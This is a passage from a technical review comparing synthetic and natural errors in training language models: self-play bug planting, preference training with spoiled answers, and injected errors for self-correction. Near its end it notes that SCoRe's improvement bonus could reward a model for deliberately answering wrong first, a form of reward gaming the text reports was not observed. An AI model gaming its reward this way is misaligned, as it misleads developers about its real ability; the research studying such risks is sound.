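A smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 41.13% to 40.40% after the same extra training, which is also too small a change to mean much. Reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs gave somewhat better results than imitation for both models, at 52.40% for the larger and 42.20% for the smaller.

Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from the bugs being accidental. The accidental bugs were also harder, since Claude Sonnet 4, whose repairs the other models imitated, solved 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones. The deliberate bugs also came from unusual instructions, which asked for faults that nobody could find by reading the code and suggested hidden changes to shared data. As expected, most of the resulting bugs were errors in bookkeeping or in copying data. Different instructions might have produced more useful bugs.

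The first round of training had a much larger effect, raising the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 25.00% to 49.87%. It used repairs of reversed code changes and SWE-smith's planted bugs. The model was also learning from Claude Sonnet 4 how to work as an agent, so the bugs don't explain the whole gain.

These scores are more than a year old. Even then, the project's best model reached 54.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 66.9% with the same tools. Stronger models have appeared since, and studies from 2026 increasingly use SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public problems are more complex.

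### Models that plant bugs for themselves

Several of these newer studies use self-play, in which one model learns both to plant bugs and to repair them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a group led by Meta gave a model real code with no bug reports and no instructions for running tests. The model had to work out how to test the code, then break it and weaken the tests so they no longer caught the bug. Automatic checks confirmed that the bug was real and that every changed file contributed to it. The same model then tried to repair the code, with the removed tests as its only description of the problem.

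Let s be the share of repair attempts that succeeded. The reward for planting a bug was

−1 if the bug failed the checks
−0.8 if s was 0 or 1
1 − 1.8 × s otherwise

The reward was highest for bugs that the model could repair only rarely. Adjusting the reward for difficulty made little difference in practice, since a simpler reward for any valid bug worked almost as well.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The self-play model also kept scoring higher than a copy trained in the same software environments by reinforcement learning on bug reports and tests that people had written or selected. This is strong evidence of transfer, because the benchmarks describe real problems in ordinary language and the self-play model had never trained on such descriptions.

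The way the model planted bugs affected the results. When simply asked for a bug, it made trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and this worked worst of the three methods tried. Removing large pieces of code worked better. The best method combined removal with undoing past changes from the project's history, so the training data included real programmers' work and wasn't entirely synthetic. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play was less effective than continuing to plant new ones.

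Later studies were less favourable to plain self-play. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, let a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, change short programs in any way. The model at first got better at repairing bugs from other sources and then got worse, most clearly on bugs that people had planted or edited. Tests can confirm that a program is broken but not that a person would write such a bug, so the model could drift towards difficult, unrealistic bugs.

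To counter this, the researchers collected 900 reference bugs, mixed some into the repair practice, and rewarded the model for planting bugs that resembled them. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired in 127 new programming tasks, each with four versions of the faulty program.

| Source of the bug | Plain self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 63.7 | 65.0 |
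| Model's failed program, edited by people | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Natural errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Natural errors by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6 | 21.3 |

The last two rows matter most here because their errors arose when models tried to solve the tasks. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repaired 9 of 127 programs containing its own natural errors (7.1%). It repaired 11 (8.7%) after plain self-play and 27 (21.3%) with reference bugs.

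A quarter of the reference bugs were natural errors by the same model on other tasks, so the improvement is not purely transfer from synthetic failures. On its own, adding the reference bugs to the repair practice raised the average across all four sources from 29.1% to 29.5%. Rewarding resemblance alone raised it to 30.9%, and doing both raised it to 36.1%. As few as 50 reference bugs helped.

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran plain self-play with a different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about the size of the variation between test runs. The model may have improved so little because it could not learn from most of the planted bugs. The training method compares several attempts at the same repair and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all of them fail or all succeed. In a sample of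 63 planted bugs with four attempts each, every attempt failed on 47 bugs and every attempt succeeded on 3, which left only 13, or about a fifth, that the model could learn from.

To solve this, they brought in a stronger model as a teacher, which fixed 17 of the 47 bugs that the student had failed to fix. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's repairs on bugs the teacher could fix reliably, then resumed reinforcement learning on bugs the student could now fix some of the time. The student's score on SWE-bench Pro reached 31.7%, compared with 29.9% for a simpler way of adding the teacher to self-play.

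A copy of the student that learned by imitating the teacher's work on more than 6,500 SWE-smith bugs, without self-play, did nearly as well on this benchmark, scoring 30.8%. But its success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 11.0% to 9.8%, while the rate for the student trained with self-play and a teacher rose to 17.2%. This suggests that practising repairs itself, unlike copying a teacher's repairs, helped the student with unfamiliar work.

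### Difficulty and variety

Training on too narrow a range of difficulty can also prevent transfer. *BuggyMLE* (2026) planted bugs in machine-learning code and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair them. Training on bugs of all difficulties helped the model solve significantly more real problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of general software repairs, but training on only easy or only hard bugs made it worse. A domain expert had judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible, so realistic bugs alone may not be enough for transfer.

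Planted bugs also tend to be of different kinds from real ones. *SWE-Lego* (2026) used a language model to sort the bugs in its training data:

| Type of bug | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic or conditions | 29.9% | 49.4% |
| Code that misuses another component's interface | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| Poor checking of inputs and boundary cases | 16.1% | 5.9% |
| Missing imports, names or attributes | 8.3% | 19.3% |

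The synthetic bugs were more often mistakes inside a piece of code, while the real ones more often involved how it interacted with other code or handled unexpected input. *SWE-Lego* treats this difference as an advantage because each source supplies what the other lacks, but that holds only if developers use both. *SWE-Hub* (2026) similarly observes that real failures often come from interactions between modules, whereas a planted bug such as a reversed comparison passes every validity check but a model learns little from it. It therefore uses an agent to plant faults that span several parts of a system. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead create new bugs by working backwards from historical fixes.

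A real program may also contain several bugs at once, some written by people and some by a model. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plant a bug in programs that already contained a human one. In a small trial, a model repaired fewer of these programs than of programs with only a human bug or only a planted one. But the mixed programs had an extra bug, which would probably have made them harder to repair wherever the bugs came from.

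Granger and colleagues would have preferred to use models' natural errors but considered collecting them at scale infeasible, because public code rarely records which parts a model wrote. Natural errors are easier to collect for short tasks with tests. Choi and colleagues did so by asking models to solve the tasks, up to 16 times each, and keeping a program that ran but failed the tests.

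## Should preference training use spoiled answers or the model's own bad answers?

Bug repair is unusual because tests can confirm that a program is broken. For most other tasks, developers rely on preference pairs. The rejected answers in these pairs can be spoiled versions of good answers or bad answers the model wrote itself.

In the few experiments that compare the two, spoiled answers have done about as well as the model's own bad answers, even though in theory the model's own should teach more, because those are the ones it needs to stop giving. But most of these experiments measured general quality, such as the share of questions a model gets right. A better score means fewer natural errors overall, but it doesn't show whether the kind of error used in training became rarer.

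### Where rejected answers come from

One method is to edit a good answer. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) told a model to insert a factual mistake, a logical flaw or an invented detail into answers from an existing collection.

Another way to get a bad answer is to ask a language model for one. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that answers questions about sound recordings. They gave a language model a description of each recording and the correct reasoning, and told it to write similar reasoning containing a misheard detail.

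A developer can also use a weaker model's answers. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to find where two accounts of an event agree or conflict. Their rejected answers came from a 1-billion-parameter model. When it gave no suitable answer, they generated a wrong one with the same length and structure as the right one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers worked better than DPO on the pairs.

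Finally, a developer can sample the model being trained and keep its bad answers. This requires a way to recognise them, and a good model may not produce many. Kim and colleagues got 4,100 usable examples from 50,000 questions by sampling their model once, and 31,400 by writing synthetic errors. A second round of sampling added 4,300 more, but 1,800 of those were for questions already covered.

### How DPO learns from a pair

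The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x) ) ]

x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a fixed copy of the model from before training. The positive number β sets how strongly a change in these probabilities counts. The function σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

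The margin m measures how far the model has shifted towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It starts at 0 because the model and its fixed copy are identical when training begins.

The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), so each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

as Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction that raises a quantity fastest. The step therefore makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of σ(−m). That weight is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.12 when m is 2 and about 0.02 when m is 4.

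Artefacts can therefore limit what the model learns about the mistake. Suppose every rejected answer includes an admission of the mistake, as the flawed reasoning in Wu and colleagues' study often did. The model can raise m to 4 just by making the admission less likely. The pair then has about one twenty-eighth of its original influence, and its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.02, even if the model has learned nothing about the mistake. The model can still learn something about the mistake early on, because the first training steps also make the mistake itself less likely.

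Answers that are too obviously bad have the same problem. The model quickly learns to tell them from good answers, and then has little pressure to learn finer distinctions.

An advantage of edited answers is that the first difference the model learns from is the error, because the wording before the edit is the same in both answers and cancels out of the formula. Two answers written separately also differ in length, tone and word choice, any of which can raise the margin.

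### Pushing down answers the model would never give

A rejected answer that the model would almost never write has another drawback. A language model picks each word by giving every option a score s and converting the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(sⱼ) over all options j

A step of size η that makes option k less likely lowers its score by η(1 − pₖ) and raises the score of every other option i by η × pᵢ, where p is the probability the model gives each option. The most likely of these other options gets the largest increase, even if it is wrong.

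Suppose a model has three options for the next word: the right one, its usual mistake and a spoiled one that it would almost never choose. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, after one step with η = 1, assuming training can adjust each score directly.

| Training step | Right word | Usual mistake | Spoiled word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 60.0 | 0.1 |
| Push down the spoiled word only | 35.2 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
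| Push up the right word, push down the spoiled word | 64.4 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Push up the right word, push down the usual mistake | 83.0 | 16.9 | 0.1 |

Lowering the probability of the spoiled word alone makes the model's usual mistake more likely. DPO also raises the probability of the right word, which cancels this side effect when both words follow the same text. Training with the spoiled word then helps, but less than training with the usual mistake. In a real model the cancellation is incomplete, because the words after the first difference follow different text and all words share the same parameters.

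DPO can also make both answers less likely, since the loss depends only on the difference between them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over answers from models with 32 or 14 billion. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during training, and the model ended up worse than it started. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own. They cite earlier work by Razin and others on the same fall in likelihood.

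### The case for sampling the model

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when it helps to train on a model's own fresh answers. In one task, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the starting model rarely wrote. Models improved faster and further when trained on answers from their latest version than on older ones. In another, the best answer was one of average length, which the starting model often wrote, and the age of the samples hardly mattered.

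The pattern makes sense because a model that has to change a lot soon stops making the mistakes in its old samples. Fresh samples also gave better results when Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to follow ordinary instructions. Methods that make bad answers less likely generally did better than methods that only imitate good ones.

These experiments scored answers by their length or with a reward model that stood in for human preferences, so they measured general quality. They compared newer samples with older ones and included no spoiled answers. Fresh sampling supplies new good answers as well as new bad ones, so some of the benefit may have come from the good ones.

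### Injecting common errors

SeaPO reports the most favourable result for spoiled answers. Rao and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. The usual approach uses the best answer as the good example and a random one of the others as the bad example. Rao and colleagues instead had the model being trained insert errors into the good answers to make the bad ones. They trained mainly with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from answers marked good or bad without needing pairs.

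Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.3 across a set of standard tests before this training, 65.7 after training on the original bad answers, and 70.2 after training on the spoiled ones. With DPO, the scores after training were 64.8 and 69.4, respectively.

One reason may be that many of the original bad answers were not very bad. A language model judge found logical errors in 11,249 of them and in 45,815 of the spoiled ones. The original bad answers also came from other models, so the experiment did not compare spoiled answers with the model's own natural errors.

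Rao and colleagues also varied how badly the model spoiled the answers. These are the results when they did not specify the type of error:

| Errors inserted | Average of all tests | School maths problems | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.3 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Minor | 66.4 | 64.4 | 49.8 |
| Moderate | 67.4 | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| Major | 68.5 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Almost entirely wrong | 64.4 | 62.1 | 45.7 |

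Training on answers that were almost entirely wrong brought no overall benefit. This fits the DPO formula, since such answers are easy to separate from good ones. However, KTO's formula is slightly different, and Rao and colleagues did not measure the margins. Every level of severity lowered accuracy on school maths, but specifying the three types of error and mixing them raised it to 75.4.

Much of the gain in average score comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions. Rao and colleagues score it in two ways and count both scores in the average. Llama 3 8B's average rose from 57.3 to 60.9, but its average on the other five tests fell from 62.6 to 61.0. Qwen2.5-7B improved on those five, from 69.7 to 72.0.

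TruthfulQA is also SeaPO's closest test of a particular natural error. If training on invented details taught the model not to invent things, it should help more on this test than training on other errors. It helped only slightly more. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 42.4 to 60.8 after training on invented details and to 59.5 after training on logical flaws. The test is multiple choice, so neither score measures how often the model invents facts when it writes its own answers.

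The quality of the spoiling mattered more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.2 on TruthfulQA after training on answers it had spoiled itself, but only 44.8 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had inserted the errors. Using a 72-billion-parameter model to insert them also gave 60.2.

### Synthetic and sampled errors compared

In the most direct comparison, Kim and colleagues trained the same audio model with wrong reasoning from two sources and tested it on three sets of questions about speech, music and other sounds. In the first experiment, they trained the model to imitate examples that included wrong reasoning followed by a correction. In the second, they first trained it to imitate correct reasoning, then used DPO with wrong reasoning as the rejected answer.

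| Training | Source of wrong reasoning | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model itself | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Imitation | Synthetic | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO | The model itself | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| DPO | Synthetic | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

In the imitation experiment, synthetic errors did better than the model's own errors on two tests and worse on the third. The comparison may have unfairly favored synthetic errors, because they provided many more examples from the same questions. With DPO, the two kinds of errors gave practically equal results.

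Kim and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to write each kind of error. Before training, it typically gave a token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 46% in its own wrong reasoning and 8% in the synthetic reasoning. After the first stage of training, just before DPO, the figures were 20% and 14%. The model had learned to write in the format of the synthetic reasoning, so it had become more likely to write the synthetic errors and less likely to write its own old ones.

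By the time DPO began, the sampled errors were no longer on-policy, which probably explains the tie. The experiment therefore can't show whether errors sampled after the first stage would have beaten the synthetic ones.

The three tests measure general accuracy, but Kim and colleagues also checked whether the model trained on synthetic errors could correct its own errors. They examined 1,132 answers in which it paused to reconsider with a phrase such as "let me listen again". It changed a wrong answer to a right one 99 times and a right answer to a wrong one 56 times. The net gain of 43 is evidence that the model could repair some natural errors. They report no matching count for the model trained on its own errors.

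Jin and colleagues made a different comparison when training a model to write book reviews in the style of a particular Amazon customer. The rejected reviews were either real reviews by other customers or reviews generated by a language model. The real ones aren't errors in the usual sense, but they are natural examples of the wrong style.

With plain DPO, the trained model's overlap with the customer's own words was higher when the rejected reviews were real (0.360) than when they were generated (0.332). Jin and colleagues' method reversed this, scoring 0.375 with real reviews and 0.386 with generated ones. On METEOR, an overlap measure that also credits synonyms, real reviews were better even with Jin and colleagues' method, at 0.344 against 0.299.

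An artefact could account for the result with plain DPO. When a person wrote every chosen review and a model wrote every rejected one, the model in training could separate them by general signs of machine writing and learn little about the customer. The proposed method avoids this by sampling ten reviews from the model and taking both the chosen and the rejected review from among them. It picks the pair with the largest value of

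σ(−m) × (q⁺ − q⁻)

where q⁺ and q⁻ are the two reviews' overlap with the customer's real one. This favours pairs that differ clearly in quality but that the model has not yet learned to separate. All the scores measure shared wording, so they show nothing about whether the reviews contained fewer errors.

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues asked whether the chosen answer needs to be good. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 standard tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the developers' own preference data raised it to 63.0, though much larger models had written many of those answers and GPT-4o had judged them.

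The 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 by itself, about the same as the model it helped to improve. Even answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored only 45.8, raised the average to 59.3 when the rejected answers came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. When Geng and colleagues trained it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings over two, the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the two examples and went beyond the number of headings in either.

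They proved a version of this for a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. Let θ_c and θ_r be the boundary directions of the better and the worse teacher, θ* the correct direction, and α_c and α_r the cosines of the angles between each teacher's direction and θ*. If the student trains to prefer the better teacher's labels, its average update points along

θ_c ÷ ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r ÷ ‖θ_r‖

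The part of this that points towards θ* has size α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor, because the teachers' shared errors cancel out. Training can still fail if the remaining errors reinforce the student's own. Geng and colleagues showed that this is unlikely for most pairs of teachers when the data have many dimensions. It may be more likely with real language models, because they learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes.

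The result supports using a weaker model's natural errors and suggests why spoiled answers can work too. An edited answer and its original are almost identical except for the inserted error, so the model mainly learns to avoid that error. The headings experiment also shows a risk, because the model will exaggerate any consistent difference between the answers. If spoiled answers are usually shorter than the originals, the model may learn to write longer answers.

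A bigger quality gap between the two answers helped only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 sets of answer pairs from models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Gains levelled off once the chosen answers were about 0.55 points better on average. All these results describe general quality.

Using the model's own answers as the chosen ones brought a much smaller gain. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model raised its score on a set of eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered its score to 63.2.

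### Judges and reward models

A reward model has to recognise bad answers others have written, so training on its own errors matters less. McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs partly to make human ratings more reliable, but a reward model can also train directly on spoiled answers.

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to edit replies to pupils who had made a maths mistake, making good replies worse or weak replies better in one respect at a time. They tested their reward models on 414 pairs of replies, written by people and language models, for which human annotators had stated a preference. Nobody had spoiled these replies, so this is a natural test, though it measures teaching quality broadly.

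After training on synthetic pairs alone, a model with 0.5 billion parameters agreed with people on 69% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 68% after training on existing pairs, which a formula ranked using human ratings of each reply. The table shows its accuracy after training on the existing pairs plus one kind of synthetic pair.

| What the synthetic pair changed | Good reply made worse | Weak reply made better |
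|---|---|---|
| Focus on the pupil's misunderstanding | 71% | 74% |
| Clarity | 73% | 69% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 71% | 69% |

Making replies worse was about as useful as making them better. Another kind of improved reply, which identified the pupil's mistake more clearly, also gave 74%, while spoiled replies that revealed the answer gave 67%.

These differences are small for a test of 414 pairs, where each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Petukhova and Kochmar also compared many mixtures on the same test, so the best score is probably partly luck. Two larger models trained on the two best mixtures reached only 68 to 70%.

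Natural errors may also be harder to recognise than planted ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. They planted errors in a strong model's answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail, and collected real conversations in which users had complained about an answer.

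A large model and a small model then revised each faulty answer, once with feedback about the problem and once without. The researchers kept the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should have preferred that one. The judge preferred it 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small model when the errors were planted, compared with 34% and 54% when they were natural.

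The judge had no special training on planted errors, so this does not test transfer. The results for natural errors are also less certain, because they depend on a separate use of the same model to check whether each revision had fixed the problem. On planted errors, these checks agreed well with a human check, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On natural errors kappa was only 0.24, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct choices.

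## Can a model learn to correct itself from injected errors?

A developer can also insert an error partway through a correct solution and train the model to notice it and continue correctly. A similar method works well for self-driving cars. Language models trained this way have mostly learned to correct injected errors but have been much worse at correcting natural ones. The clearest exception is an experiment in which the models' training included errors and corrections from the start.

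### Steering back to the road

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van in under five minutes by watching a human driver. Good drivers stay on the road, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back to it. According to Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN*, the program created such examples by making 14 shifted or rotated copies of each camera image and calculating the right steering direction for each.

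Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, did something similar with 60 days of recorded driving. They moved the recorded car off its path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back. In 20 simulated tests that started with the car off course, a model trained without these examples never recovered. Adding them raised the recovery rate to 50%, and further changes that gave less weight to imitating the driver raised it to 100%. The tests also used staged departures, so these figures don't measure transfer to natural errors, but the final model also drove a real car.

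How large should the disturbances be? Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, studied this with robots that learn from demonstrations. A program disturbs the controls while a person demonstrates a task, which forces the person to show how to recover. If the robot's error at each step is between 0 and 1, then

|error on the demonstrations − error when the robot acts alone| ≤ T × √(D ÷ 2)

Here T is the number of steps, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the robot's behaviour differs from the disturbed demonstrations. The best disturbances therefore imitate the robot's own mistakes, which Laskey and colleagues estimated from a partly trained robot. A real robot clearing a path to a bottle in a crowded cupboard succeeded 49% of the time when trained on undisturbed demonstrations, 79% when trained on disturbed ones, and 72% when the disturbances were stronger.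 In simulated walking tasks, random noise not tuned to the robot's errors worked poorly.

Another option is to let the learner make its own mistakes and have an expert supply the right action for the situations it gets into, as in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The driving system that inspired Wu and colleagues was also trained this way. According to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), the system drove in a simulator and learned from its own departures from the lane, with the right actions supplied by a second model that could see where the human driver had ended up. Wu and colleagues instead describe its training as random shifts of the camera.

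A version trained only on recordings of human driving settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 simulated tests. Both versions trained on their own driving passed all 24, although they were slightly worse at predicting what a human driver would do. The precedent Wu and colleagues cite therefore supports training on a model's own errors, but offers little evidence about training on random ones.

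Goff and colleagues also had trouble with an artefact in one simulator, which distorted the picture more as the car moved further from its recorded path. The driving system learned to steer by the distortion, so the researchers limited how much information about each picture could reach the part of the system that steered.

Driving suits the method because a few numbers can describe where a car is in its lane, while mistakes in reasoning have no such simple description. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) shifts the camera by up to one metre and turns it by up to five degrees, and the network learns to recover from errors within that range.

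### Injecting errors into sums and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues tested the method on language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The other was to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles in which a player can always find a cell with only one possible number.

In the 1234 × 5678 example, the script changed a correct sum, 96252, to 106252. After the wrong line it inserted "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct line. The training loss was

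loss = −sum of log π(token | all the text before it), leaving out the tokens in the wrong line

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The model could read the wrong line, but training did not reward it for writing one. It learned only to admit the mistake and continue correctly.

For each model and task, the researchers trained one copy on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of solutions had one to four errors in random places. The copy trained on the mixture was less than 5 points more accurate at multiplication. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

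To test whether the models could correct mistakes, the researchers cut off flawed solutions just after the first error and had the error-trained copy continue them. The synthetic errors came from the script, and the natural ones from the copy trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the error-trained copy recognised the error, for the cases where the paper gives exact figures.

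| Model and task | Synthetic errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of synthetic ones. It repeated the original mistake in a quarter of all the cases it failed to correct. Choosing words more randomly did not remove the gap between synthetic and natural errors for any of the three models.

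Self-correction probably does not explain most of the improvement on Sudoku. If Qwen recognised its own errors as rarely as it recognised the other copy's, it could have solved at most about 8% of the puzzles it would otherwise have failed, too few to explain a gain of about 10 points. Seeing bad moves followed by good ones may have taught it to make fewer bad moves.

Larger models without this training also struggle to recover. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models explicitly corrected an injected error in 27% of the continuations tested. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, and concluded that the main obstacle was noticing errors while reasoning. Inserting expressions of uncertainty did steer the models away from wrong paths. But noticing errors is not the only difficulty,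 because the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of an error was known.

### Why coverage was not enough

Poor coverage of natural errors is the obvious possible explanation, since artificial noise prepared translation systems for real misspellings only when it altered words in similar ways. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation for multiplication. They took 100 flawed solutions from a copy of each model trained on clean data, cut each solution just before its first mistake, and used the script to generate 10,000 errors at that point. At least one generated error exactly matched the natural one in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma.

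This test is lenient because, with so many attempts, even an error that the script produces once in 2,000 attempts would almost certainly appear. But for 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's, the script had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact mistake on a single attempt. Missing error types therefore cannot explain most of the failure on multiplication. They could still explain some of the failure on Sudoku, where the researchers did not measure coverage.

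A more likely explanation is that the injected errors occur in different places from natural ones. The script put errors in random places, including many where the model would almost never go wrong. Natural errors occur where the model already assigns the wrong step a high probability, and whatever led it to write that step may also lead it to accept the step when it checks.

Suppose 10% of steps are hard for a model and the rest are easy. It makes a mistake on 30% of hard steps and 0.1% of easy ones, and it notices 30% of mistakes on hard steps and 99% on easy ones. If a script spreads errors evenly, the model will notice

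0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 92%

of them. But about 97% of its natural errors fall on hard steps, so it will notice only

0.03 × 99% + 0.97 × 30% ≈ 32%

of those. The script could produce every one of the natural errors and the gap would remain.

Wu and colleagues did not establish this interpretation. They attribute the failure to errors that depend on context, but leave the mechanism open. They also suggest that a model may learn to compute a step and to check it separately, without learning to use the check to change its answer. That would explain why Qwen could flag a mistake and then repeat it.

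They largely ruled out another explanation, that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They tested Qwen on Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet it recognised even fewer natural errors there than in multiplication.

The best support for the first explanation comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on artificial school maths problems in which some quantities depend on others. The most common mistake was to start computing a quantity before knowing everything it depended on. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could predict with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. At the points where the model made its first mistake, the classifier correctly classified the quantity as not ready only about 60% of the time. The preceding part of *Physics of Language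 Models* (2024) also found that many mistakes were systematic, because the model's internal state wrongly represented a quantity as ready.

A direct test would inject errors at the points where a model tends to go wrong and see whether it recognises fewer of them than of errors injected elsewhere. The result is uncertain, because Richter and Wehrheim's bug detector gained little from bugs planted where real ones had been.

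The natural errors in Wu and colleagues' test also came from a sister model, so the test did not measure how well a model corrects errors it has just made itself. The two models started out identical and learned from mostly similar data, so they probably found the same steps hard. Wu and colleagues also say their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not train any models with it.

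### Practising on fresh mistakes

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) did make that comparison. The models answered a question, then tried again after a prompt saying there might be an error. The prompt was the same whether or not the first answer was right.

One method, Pair-SFT, trained a model to imitate corrections, using its own wrong answers paired with right ones. The mistakes were natural, but they were all collected before training began. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own latest answers.

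The difference is clearest in programming. The first column of the table shows how often each version of Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. The other two columns show each version's accuracy on new tasks before and after it tried to correct itself. SCoRe is the paper's reinforcement learning method.

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | First attempt | Second attempt |
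|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe, but its own answers got worse on the second attempt. A developer who tested it only on other models' mistakes would have concluded that the training worked.

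SCoRe avoids outdated errors by having the model produce new first attempts throughout training, but this was not enough by itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to give its best first answer and then leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it makes the first, so that the two attempts become less alike. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. Leaving out a penalty that limits how far the model can change, the total reward is

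r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, giving the right answer twice earns 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 1.

This formula could reward a model for getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened on MATH, a set of competition problems. The first attempt was right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 of these problems.

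| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
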